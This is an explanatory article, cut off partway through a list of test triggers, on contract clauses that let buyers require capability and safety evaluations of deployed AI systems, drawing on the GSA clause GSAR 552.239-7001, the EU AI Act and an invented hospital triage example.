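# Contractual Rights to Require Capability or Safety Evaluations of Deployed AI Systems

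## What a right to require an evaluation is

A contractual right to require an evaluation entitles the buyer of an AI system to have it tested again once it is in use. The contract sets out when the buyer may ask for a test, who runs it and what the seller must do to make it possible. Public buyers can use standard wording, such as a September 2026 clause from the US General Services Administration (the federal government's purchasing agency) or the European Commission's 2025 model clauses. Private buyers usually have to negotiate the right themselves.

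### The supply chain and the product that changes

Firms now tend to assemble AI systems from several sources instead of building them whole, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues describe in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They used more than 13,000 public documents to trace a network of about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work.

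The developer trains the model. An integrator builds a product around it by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to databases and adding filters. The deployer uses the product in its own work or offers it to others, and the end user types the question or reads the answer. A single company can hold several of these roles. In each contract, the supplier is whoever sells the system, whether developer or integrator, and the customer is whoever buys it.

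In an invented example, a hospital group buys a triage assistant for its emergency departments under a three-year contract. The assistant reads the patient's account of the symptoms and the nurse's notes, then proposes a level of urgency, which the nurse confirms or changes. The supplier is an integrator that built the assistant on another company's model. That company, the developer, hosts the model on its own servers and rents out access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Before signing, the hospital group and the integrator ran the assistant on 2,000 past cases, and it reached the accuracy they had agreed on. The hospital group has no contract with the developer.

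A year later, that result may describe a system that no longer exists. The developer may have replaced the hosted model, or the integrator may have rewritten the assistant's instructions or given it a new tool, such as one for booking appointments. The result may also stop applying if the hospital group starts using the assistant for children, because all 2,000 test cases were adults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

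Small changes matter because the parts of such a system affect one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's passing complaint leads to a formal report on him. Testing the language model alone would not have caught this problem, because the model only responded to the input it received.

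No one in the chain is well placed to notice this, either. Neumann and Singh point out that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. An integrator that builds on another firm's model cannot probe it as it would its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines this difficulty for firms that must explain their systems' predictions.

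### The definition

An evaluation right is a contractual right to test a deployed AI system or have it tested, with a matching duty on the other party. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation operating it. A contract needs the narrower sense because the supplier has to know what it has agreed to allow.

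The integrator's duty matters as much as the hospital group's permission to test. If the integrator's terms merely allowed the group to try difficult cases on the assistant, the group would have no dependable way of doing so, because the integrator could still cap the number of requests, suspend the account for traffic that looks suspicious, or decline to disclose which version of the model gave the answers.

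A customer can require two kinds of evaluation of a deployed system, and the clause should name both if the customer wants both. A capability evaluation measures what the system can do, including things it is not meant to do. A safety evaluation tests whether the system behaves acceptably and whether its safeguards work. These safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors intended to stop it from using or revealing a capability.

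Suppose the integrator has connected the triage assistant to the appointments system. A capability evaluation would test whether the assistant can also use that connection to cancel other patients' appointments or open records from other departments. In a safety evaluation, testers might describe chest pain in vague or misspelt words, sometimes as patients who insist they are fine, and count how often the assistant proposes a low urgency. The assistant may underrate chest pain even if it has no alarming abilities. It may also be able to cancel other patients' appointments but never do so in ordinary use. If the contract refers only to "safety testing", the integrator can argue that it doesn't cover a search for unintended abilities.

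### What the right is easily confused with

A *warranty of performance* is a promise that the system will reach a stated level. It gives the customer a claim if the system falls short, but no way to find out whether it has. Many customers do not get even that promise. The law firm Allens' *Guide to AI procurement* (2025) reports that vendors commonly insist on supplying AI systems "as is" and often resist warranting that a system matches its documentation, because models keep changing. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, also finds broad disclaimers of accuracy and fitness in standard agreements, but sees more deals with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix problems. A warranty and an evaluation right work best together, because the customer can then test the system against the level the vendor promised.

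A *right to documents* lets the customer read what the supplier or developer has already found, for instance in test reports and update logs. Documents cost less than tests, and a tester needs them to interpret results. But the supplier chose the conditions of the tests they describe. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A confidential report could give the conditions and still leave the customer unable to tell whether negative findings had been softened or withheld.

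In an *audit of records and procedures*, an examiner checks whether an organisation did what it undertook to do, such as keeping logs and reviewing incidents. The organisation can pass this audit even if the assistant misjudges sepsis. The word "audit" can be confusing because its scope varies. Brundage and colleagues include the evaluation of systems in what they call frontier AI auditing, whereas a commercial contract may give "audit rights" that cover only documents, in which case the customer may be unable to run a single test case. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, notes that parties often agree on scoped audit rights because full transparency can conflict with the supplier's intellectual property.

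An *acceptance test* takes place at delivery and determines whether the customer must take the system and pay for it. Allens considers traditional acceptance tests unlikely to be adequate for custom-built AI systems, and recommends monitoring and testing throughout the system's life. Wiggin adds that because the same input can produce different outputs, a threshold measured over many runs works better than a single pass or fail. The hospital group can still use its 2,000 acceptance-test cases as a baseline for any later result.

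Real clauses do not always fit one of these descriptions. Wiggin describes an arrangement in which a supplier that repeatedly misses agreed levels of accuracy or bias must let the customer bring in independent experts to find the root cause. This resembles a warranty, since it applies only after the supplier has broken a promise, but also an evaluation right, since outsiders examine the system. It is better classified by what the experts may do. If they may run the assistant on cases of their own choosing, the hospital group has an evaluation right with a narrow trigger; if they may only read logs and interview engineers, it has an audit right. Either way, the hospital group must already know that performance has fallen, so the clause is little help with faults that the agreed measures miss.

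### A regulator's power to test

The EU AI Act, by contrast, creates a public power to evaluate models. *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate such a model on two grounds. It may assess whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access through APIs or further technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

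The European Commission can require access on terms that few suppliers would accept in a contract. Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the system's state during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and modify. Evaluators may receive all the access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

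These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* treats these requests as a sign of what the Office now expects of developers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may then conduct its own evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

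None of this lets the hospital group require a test. Article 92 covers the developer's model, not the triage assistant. The AI Office decides whether to test, and nothing in the article entitles a customer to ask for an evaluation or see its result. The integrator is slightly better off, because Article 89(2) lets a company that builds on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission if it suspects the developer of breaching its duties under the Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) calls this channel narrower and more technical than the Office's general complaints tool. The Office still decides what to do about the complaint.

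### The parts of a complete clause

Proposals for city contracts suggest what a full clause should contain. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give a city and independent reviewers access to models, logs, interfaces and named staff, extend the review to suppliers whose work is material to the system, and name the office that may pause the system or end its use. The minimum terms in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) include independent audit rights, an update schedule with its costs, triggers for pause and rollback, and new authorisation when the system's scope changes. A testing clause adapted from such lists has nine parts. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

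| Part | What the clause settles | The hospital group's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or date that allows the customer to demand a test | The developer replaces the hosted model |
| Object | The model alone, or the whole system as configured | The assistant with its instructions, filters and databases |
| Tester | The customer, the supplier, or an independent evaluator that belongs to neither | A university laboratory |
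| Method | The cases, the measures and the pass mark | 500 past cases, with a limit on how many urgent patients the assistant may underrate |
| Assistance | The staff, accounts and test environment that the supplier must provide | A copy of the live system and an engineer to answer questions |
| Access | Inputs and outputs only (black-box access), or also the model's weights and internal activations (white-box access) | Inputs, outputs and the integrator's logs |
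| Confidentiality | Who may see the results and the supplier's secrets | Both parties and the health regulator |
| Cost | Who pays for the test and for any repeat | The integrator after a model change, otherwise the hospital group |
| Consequence | What follows a failed or refused test | A return to the previous version until the integrator has corrected the fault |

A gap in one part can make the others ineffective. The trigger in the example is useless unless somebody tells the hospital group that the developer has replaced the model. The consequence depends on the previous version still being available, and only the developer can keep it running. The integrator can safely promise notice of a replacement and access to the previous version only if its own contract with the developer secures them. This is the purpose of a flow-down, a duty to impose a contract's terms on one's own suppliers.

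The right needs to define with particular care what is being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited, but they also want separate assessments of how systems act in high-risk settings. The second point matters more for the hospital group because its patients use the configured assistant, and a good result for the bare model would not show that the integrator's filters and databases leave the model's judgement unimpaired.

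### Why use a contract, and why not

The most obvious advantage of a contractual right is that it can take effect quickly. Help Net Security reports that EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A hospital group that signs a contract today can have a testing duty in force tomorrow, whatever the Act may later require of triage systems.

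A contract can also tailor an evaluation to the setting where the system will be used. For example, a hospital group can use a schedule to its contract to require a test designed around its own patients, which no legislator will do for it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of algorithmic fairness at a public employment agency, recommends evaluating high-risk systems against meaningful outcomes in the setting where they operate instead of relying solely on predefined audit procedures. It also warns that, without clear requirements at procurement, deployers may lack the information to govern the systems they buy.

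Contracts also reach beyond a statute's territory. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) study firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt that may not be among the clearest cases where the Act applies, but still face audit clauses and requests for test evidence from European customers. They caution that such a clause does not by itself subject a firm to every duty in the Act. A very large customer can have a similar effect where no statute exists. The US Defense Department's requirements can become de facto rules for the industry and spread beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

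That last case also shows the main weakness of a contractual right to an evaluation, which is that it serves those with bargaining power. Cen and colleagues observe that in a concentrated market a few actors can set the terms of access. Shelkey finds that the buyers who press for audit rights and performance warranties are sophisticated ones, and that vendors resist some of these terms even from them. Allens lists each side's leverage among the factors that determine what a customer can get, and warns of linked terms of use that vendors can update at will. The hospital group may well get its clause from an integrator that wants the sale, but the developer has much less reason to change its standard terms for the integrator's customer.

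The results usually stay private. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outside assessors access to non-public information typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If the hospital group's test shows that the assistant underrates sepsis, another hospital using the same product may never hear of it, and may pay for the same test or run none. Brundage and colleagues prefer shared independent audits partly because each buyer would not have to run its own investigation. A contract clause could help by letting the customer warn other users, though the supplier has an obvious reason to object.

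Coverage is therefore patchy. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the American reliance on "regulation by contract" flexible yet "profoundly inadequate". That criticism concerns military AI, where the stakes and the secrecy are unusual, and it applies less to a hospital that wants to know whether its own assistant still works. A contract clause may be the hospital's only way to find out. But a clause is a poor substitute for public rules when the people at risk, here the patients, are not parties to the contract. They have no say in the terms, and whether anyone tests the assistant again depends on what the hospital group thought to ask for and was in a position to insist on.

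## Who runs the test: four forms of clause

An evaluation clause has to name a tester, and many of its other terms depend on that choice. A customer that runs its own tests needs access to the system and permission to use it. If the supplier runs the tests, the customer needs a report it can trust. If an outsider runs them, somebody has to appoint and pay that outsider. Some contracts reverse the usual duty and require the customer to test the system to keep a protection the developer has promised it.

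### The customer tests the live system

Under GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause in the acquisition regulation of the US General Services Administration (GSA), the customer runs the tests. GSA buys for other federal agencies as well as for itself, so its wording appears in many contracts. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October.

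The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated assessments at any time. The government could use its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by a set rule, to test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces for running the benchmarks automatically on the live production system that government staff used.

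The draft specified the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the tests covered the whole system, not just the model. With this term, the hospital group in the earlier example could run its 500 past cases through the same assistant its nurses use.

The word "automated" narrows the right. It suits tests that a program can send and score by the thousand, but it fits less well with manual testing, in which specialists might spend a week trying to get past the system's safeguards, adjusting each prompt to the last answer. The government could presumably let such specialists in as ordinary users, because the draft's licence covered authorised staff and contractors, but the contractor had to provide tools only for automated benchmarks. A private customer that wants both kinds of testing should name both in the contract.

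#### Keeping the benchmark secret

Under the March draft, the government did not have to disclose its benchmarks, test data or methods. A supplier that knows the questions can tune the system to them, and its score is then weak evidence of how the system handles anything else. But the questions are hard to keep secret once testing starts, because they have to pass through the supplier's system.

GSA dealt with this by classifying the benchmarks as "Government Data". The contractor could not use this data to train or improve a model, had to keep it separate from other customers' data, and had to delete it when the contract ended. Its staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and had to log each occasion. The government could therefore reuse the benchmarks after a model update with less worry that the new model had learned the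 answers.

Private customers can easily adopt this ban on training. The hospital group's 500 cases lose much of their value if the integrator or the developer trains on them, and a standard confidentiality term may forbid disclosing the cases to others without forbidding training on them. The group should therefore add an explicit ban to its contract.

#### Time with the successor model

The March draft was also meant to give the government time to test a new model before losing the old one. The contractor had to "use reasonable effort" to provide access to both at once, with the new model's documentation, for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor.

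The test would be much better with access to both models, because the hospital group could run the same cases through each version in the same week. If the old model underrated 10 urgent patients and the new one underrated 25, the group would know that harder cases had not caused the difference. It would still have to allow for chance variation between runs.

But the promise required only "reasonable effort", which could excuse a contractor whose developer switches the old model off, and the draft did not define major and minor versions. The draft also let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraph on successor models but gave no such permission for the paragraph on government assessments, so the right to test was more secure than the right to do so in time.

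#### What the June draft changed

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with the June draft, which covered large language models (LLMs) instead of AI systems in general. The June draft kept the unannounced assessments and the government's own benchmarks, but the government could no longer keep them secret if it cited biased AI as the basis for action against the contractor.

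GSA's March draft barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's or the developer's discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues report that GSA had also removed this term by June. Refusals are among the safeguards that a safety evaluation checks, so the term could have pressured a contractor to remove what the government was entitled to test.

The June draft was stricter in another respect. It required the contractor to ensure compliance with a set of "Unbiased AI Principles", which called for truthful answers and political neutrality, whereas the March draft required only "commercial efforts" to meet them. If the agency ended the contract because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor owed the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, or taking it out of use. The March draft put no limit on this liability, but the June draft required the contracting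 officer, who handles the contract for the government, to set a cap as a percentage of the contract's value. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to correct the fault before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Under the two drafts, the government could suspend a system after a bad safety score or a bad neutrality score. The contractor would have risked paying decommissioning costs under this paragraph only if the system failed on neutrality or truthfulness, because the drafts tied that payment to the Unbiased AI Principles.

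#### Industry's objections

ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, objected most to the secret benchmarks. It argued that a contractor could work in good faith towards neutrality and still lose the contract because the government understood the word differently. Different agencies might apply different tests, and a new administration might change them. Bidders would raise their prices to cover that risk, and small firms without large legal departments might not bid at all.

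ACT conceded that publishing the tests would invite companies to build models that pass only those tests. It therefore asked only for a high-level description of what the government would measure, set when the contract is signed, and a reasonable time to fix problems before termination. This is a sensible compromise. The hospital group could tell its integrator that it will measure how often the assistant underrates urgent patients, and what rate it will accept, without revealing any test cases. The integrator could then run similar tests itself and would have no grounds to claim that the result surprised it.

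Integrators had a different complaint, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised on behalf of government contractors in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Whether a system answers neutrally depends largely on the model's training, which integrators don't control. An integrator might configure everything correctly and still face decommissioning costs because of how the developer's model behaves. The Coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for failures caused by their own configuration, actions or omissions. It also asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" with objective criteria or to refer to an established evaluation framework.

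The Coalition's rule on liability would be fair to integrators but would leave a gap in the customer's protection. When the hospital group finds that the assistant underrates sepsis, it may be unable to tell whether the model or the integrator's instructions caused the error, and it can claim only against the integrator. A better rule would keep the integrator responsible for correcting or withdrawing the faulty assistant whatever the cause, but limit its financial liability when the fault lies in the model.

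The Coalition also criticised leaving the cap blank, because a firm cannot price a risk when the contracting officer fills in the figure at award. It proposed a standard cap and a period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a fault.

#### The final text

The details below come from press and law-firm reports, which quote some paragraphs of the final text and summarise others. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the paragraph that keeps the right to automated assessments and lists the same factors as in March. The article does not mention the contractor's duty to supply interfaces or the rule on secret benchmarks, so a contractor would need to check the clause itself for both.

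| Matter | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Those in which LLM functions are a material feature and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it |
| Notice of a planned change | 30 days for changes to the disclosed AI systems or to service providers | 30 days for any material change | 30 days for any material change; five business days after the provider's own notice if the provider withdraws a model |
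| Notice of weaker safeguards, more bias or worse performance | Seven days after the contractor identifies the change | Seven days | Seven days |
| Suspension | Until the contractor has dealt with performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage of the contract's value, set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The limit on decommissioning costs is lower than the percentage alone suggests, because GSA also changed the amount it applies to. If a contract has five orders of $2 million each and one goes wrong, the contractor now owes at most $500,000, or 25% of that order. If the contracting officer had written 25% into the June draft, the limit would have been $2.5 million, or 25% of all five orders.

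GSA made other concessions too. According to a law firm's comparison published on Mondaq (2026), the duty to ensure neutrality has become a duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Contractors now have to pass the required terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. But the clause still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, which had been one of the industry's main worries.

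By contrast, GSA broadened the government's right to suspend use of the system, which no longer depends on identifying a performance issue. A failed benchmark can still support a suspension but is no longer required for one. This is probably the right priority for a customer, because an agency that sees an alarming result can stop using the system first and argue about the benchmark later, while the contractor's bill stays within a known limit. A private supplier that accepts the same term will want to settle whether the customer keeps paying during the suspension.

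The final rules on successor models show how little an integrator can promise. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that when a developer withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the developer's notice and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. The agency would have about 53 days to test the replacement if the developer gave 60 days' notice, but only about a week if it gave two weeks. Legal 500 does not report a minimum period like the 30 and 15 days in the March draft.

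The seven days for giving notice run from the day the contractor identifies a harmful change, so a contractor that never tests for bias or weaker safeguards may have nothing to report. The government's right to run its own assessments makes up for this if the government uses it regularly, without waiting for a notice.

Two further deadlines help a customer decide when to look more closely. According to Legal 500, the contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it, and an incident affecting government data in an LLM within 72 hours of its discovery. After such an incident, the contractor must preserve the evidence for 90 days and send daily updates until it has resolved the problem. An evaluator who arrives within those 90 days can try to reproduce what happened.

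The clause should also help a tester find the source of a fault. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, when a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or calling other tools, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps. The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. For a system like the triage assistant, the summary might still show that the system retrieved the wrong patient's notes before it proposed a low urgency.

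#### How the final text was received

Several critics of the drafts welcomed the result. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the Unbiased AI Principles, a reaction quoted in the title of FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She called the old requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the firmer right of suspension because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways".

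Their remaining worry is about what the government may test for. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that an agency could use the phrase to reject a company it dislikes. Anex-Ries sees a smaller version of the same risk in the new duty of accuracy. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, found many improvements but still expects some terms to deter technology companies from selling to the government.

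According to FedScoop, a GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using the comments to reduce duplicated work, clarify definitions and make the clause commercially workable. The changes to the cap and the neutrality duty support this account, but the open-ended list of test factors does not. That list was the easiest of these problems to fix, because GSA could have described what "ideological content" covers while keeping every benchmark secret.

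More changes may follow. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, but the general rules in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, require them to give "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor should get something of value in return.

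### The supplier tests and reports

A supplier can usually test its own system for less than anyone else because it already has the staff, the test environment and a record of past faults. But it also has a reason to prefer favorable results, so the clause must require a report specific enough for the customer to question.

The European Commission's 2025 model clauses rely heavily on testing by the supplier. One version covers high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, such as those used for emergency triage, and a lighter version covers other systems. A public body attaches the clauses to its main contract and fills in the annexes, where it can specify, for example, the level of accuracy.

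In the high-risk version, the supplier must test the system before delivery to check that it complies with the clauses and that the measures against known risks work. The public body can require a test in its own environment. The supplier must also document the tests, hand over the documentation and keep it up to date during the contract. A public hospital could use these terms to require its integrator to test the assistant on the hospital's network, with its record system, before any nurse relied on it.

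The high-risk version also requires a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the company that puts the system on the market carries out this assessment itself. The Act requires no such assessment for other systems, so a buyer that uses the light version depends more on the tests and accuracy levels it has written into the contract.

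Both versions impose stronger duties before delivery than after it. Once the system is in use, the supplier has to keep its risk management and documents current, but updating documents is a weaker duty than running a named test within a fixed number of days. A customer that wants a new test whenever the model changes should add that duty explicitly. The consequences of a failure depend on the main contract, because the model clauses leave liability and payment to it.

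Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can regulate AI through their contracts. He argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that buyers often lack the technical skill to set requirements and check them, and that the companies they are supposed to control end up deciding what counts as adequate. He wrote mainly about British policy, but the objection applies with some force to a model clause whose annexes are blank. An inexperienced buyer may fill in the annex with the level of accuracy the supplier says is usual, then receive a report that the system has reached it.

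This is a good reason to distrust a supplier's pass mark, but a weaker one for doing without the supplier's tests, since the buyer in this example would otherwise have no results. The hospital group could base the acceptable rate of underrated patients on its own nurses' past performance, which it knows better than the integrator does, and let the integrator run the test.

GSA's clause also includes some supplier reporting. In the March and June drafts, a contractor giving notice of weakened safeguards had to describe the change, its purpose, how it had evaluated the change and any new limitations. These are useful headings for any supplier's report because they make it harder to present a new version as an improvement without mentioning what it does worse. On request, the contractor also had to provide its testing methods, known biases and performance figures, but only from "existing commercial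 documentation", so it did not have to run new tests.

An integrator may be unable to obtain even existing documents. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that information about a model's logic and internal testing belongs to the developer, which doesn't disclose it to the firms that build on the model. It accepted that an integrator can document its own work, including its instructions to the model, its checks on document retrieval and the samples it has taken of the system's answers. Those records would cover much of what can go wrong with the triage assistant, and the hospital group should insist on at least this much. Contracts further up the chain would have to provide for access to the developer's information.

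### An independent evaluator tests

An independent evaluator makes most sense when the parties do not trust each other's results, or when neither has the skill to run the test. This form costs more than the others, and the contract has to set up a relationship among three parties instead of two.

*Appointment* comes first, because a dispute over the evaluator can delay the test for months. If the supplier chooses, the customer may suspect the evaluator of favoring the supplier. A customer with a free choice may pick one of the supplier's competitors or a consultancy that hopes to sell a replacement. The parties can avoid both problems by listing two or three acceptable laboratories in the contract, while they are still on good terms. The customer then picks from the list, and the supplier can object only on a stated ground, such as a conflict of interest. If none of the listed laboratories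 is still available, a professional body named in the contract can appoint another.

The audit article in the Commission's model clauses is simpler. The public body may carry out the audit or have someone else do it, and the supplier must cooperate. Letting the customer choose the auditor suits a city or ministry with no commercial interest in the result. But "audit" may again mean only a review of documents, so a customer that expects the evaluator to run the system on new cases should write that into the article.

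The private arrangement that Wiggin describes, which brings in outside experts after repeated failures, solves a different problem. The supplier accepts outsiders more readily because it can keep them away by performing well. The customer pays for them only after something has gone wrong, but it gives up early warning. The hospital group might accept this for the assistant's general accuracy, but it would be a poor choice for sepsis, where the group would want an outside examination after the first serious case.

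*Cost* is best assigned to the party responsible for it. The party that asks for a test can pay for it, with the supplier refunding the price if the system misses the agreed threshold. This discourages needless tests without making the customer pay to uncover the supplier's failure. It also gives the supplier a reason to dispute the threshold afterwards, so the parties have to set it before testing begins. A flat annual sum for testing avoids that dispute, though the supplier will probably add the sum to its price.

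The value of an independent evaluator depends on *reporting*. A supplier that sees the draft first and can ask for changes could soften it. The evaluator should send the same report to both parties at the same time. The supplier can then correct factual errors and mark trade secrets within a fixed period, but it should not be able to delay the findings. If the hospital group wants to show the report to its regulator or to other hospitals, it needs permission in advance, because the evaluator will usually sign a confidentiality agreement before starting work.

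This form is close to customer-run testing, because a customer with the right to test can hire a laboratory to do the work if the contract lets the customer's contractors use the system. GSA included such a term in the March draft's licence. The laboratory brings expertise, but the supplier may regard it as the customer's adviser and contest a bad result. Appointing the laboratory jointly takes time at the start but makes that objection much harder to raise.

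### The customer owes the developer a test

Developers sometimes want their customers to do the testing. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, introduced in 2023, is an example. Microsoft promises to defend commercial customers against claims that the output of its AI products infringes copyright, and to pay the resulting judgments or settlements. Customers that build their own products on models Microsoft hosts must first meet certain conditions, including one on testing.

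Microsoft's first published terms for its Azure OpenAI Service required the customer to test its product for the output of other people's content. The customer could use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke such output, or systematic measurement. If the tests showed significant, continuing reproduction of other people's content, the customer had to address it. The customer also had to keep a report of the results and its countermeasures, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arose. Microsoft revises these conditions, so a customer should check those in force for its own product before relying on the protection.

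Legally this is a condition rather than a duty. A customer that skips the test loses the promised protection, so enforcement costs Microsoft little because it has no need to sue. The customer has a strong reason to comply if it fears a copyright claim. However, a customer that launches a product without testing it may not notice its mistake for years, because it sees no difference until somebody sues.

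Requiring the customer to run the test is arguably reasonable. The customer writes the instructions, connects the databases and decides who may use the product, all of which affect the output. Microsoft cannot examine every product its customers build. The customer also has the best chance of finding a fault before it harms anyone, and might not look for one if Microsoft covered the loss regardless.

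The test is narrow as a safety measure, though. It checks for copied text or code, because copyright is the risk that Microsoft has agreed to bear. If the integrator had built the triage assistant on such a service, the assistant could pass every required test and still underrate chest pain. The hospital group would not automatically benefit from the protection either, since the integrator is the developer's customer. The group should ask the integrator whether it has met the conditions and request a copy of the report.

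A developer could apply the same design to other risks. For example, it might promise to share the cost of claims over wrong medical advice with any deployer that tests the product on its own patients and reports serious failures. Deployers would then have a financial reason to test, and the developer would learn how its model performs in settings it cannot see. However, the developer might write conditions so demanding that few customers meet them, and the protection would rarely pay out.

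### Choosing a tester

The four forms differ in what the tester knows and in what it would like to find.

| Tester | Cost | Expertise | Independence | Knowledge of the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, for its own purposes | Falls on the customer, apart from any tools the supplier must provide | Often limited, and hardest for small customers | Free of the supplier's interest, but may want an excuse to leave or pay less | Highest |
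| Supplier, with a report to the customer | Lowest, since the staff and test environment already exist | High for its own product, lower for a model it has bought in | Lowest | Partial, unless it tests in the customer's setting |
| Independent evaluator | Highest, with time needed for appointment and preparation | High if the parties choose well | Highest, if neither party controls the report | Low at first |
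| Customer, as a condition of the developer's promise | Falls on the customer | As limited as the customer's own, though the developer can prescribe the method | Weak, because the customer wants to keep its protection | High, but for one risk only |

Buyers tend to give too little weight to whether the tester knows how the system will be used. An outside laboratory may be excellent at finding ways around a model's safeguards and still not know that nurses in a particular emergency department write "CP" for chest pain. If its test cases say "chest pain" instead, the assistant may pass and then fail in the department. The hospital group can prevent this by supplying the cases itself and having the laboratory run and score them.

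An independent tester matters most when money or a public decision depends on the result. For a routine check after a small update, the hospital group would gain little from using one, and the check would take several weeks longer. A supplier's report, backed by tests on a few hundred of the group's own cases, should be enough to show whether the assistant has become noticeably worse. But once the group wants to suspend the assistant and recover its costs, the integrator will challenge any test that the group ran alone.

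Who should run the test also depends on the customer's size. GSA can write its own benchmarks and spread the expense over many agencies. A single clinic cannot, so a right to run automated assessments would be of little use to it without someone to prepare the tests. The clinic would do better to require the supplier's results for each new version and join other clinics in paying an evaluator once a year.

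For a customer the size of the hospital group, a mixture is the best choice. The integrator tests each new version before release and reports the results. The group then runs its secret cases on the configured assistant, keeping access to the old version during the tests. If the two results disagree, or if a patient comes to serious harm, either party can call in a laboratory from the agreed list. The contract should also specify which result counts in the meantime. The group should insist on its own, at least for the decision to stop using the assistant, because carrying on by mistake may kill a patient, which is worse than the money and nurses' time lost to a mistaken pause.

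## The events that trigger a test

The contract's triggers determine when the customer may call for a test. A good trigger is an event that the customer can learn about and prove without first running the test. Several obvious candidates fail this condition.

### Eight kinds of trigger

A *fixed date* is the easiest trigger to prove. But if the hospital group tests the triage assistant every June and the developer replaces the model in July, nurses will use the new one for eleven months before anyone checks it. A fixed date is still worth having because regular tests catch gradual changes that no single event marks.

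A *new model version* trigger covers the July replacement, provided the contract defines "version". If the developer stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run and keeps the old name, it can maintain that there is no new version, even though the assistant may now answer borderline cases differently. The clause should cover any change to the weights, their precision or the model that receives the requests, whatever the developer calls the change.

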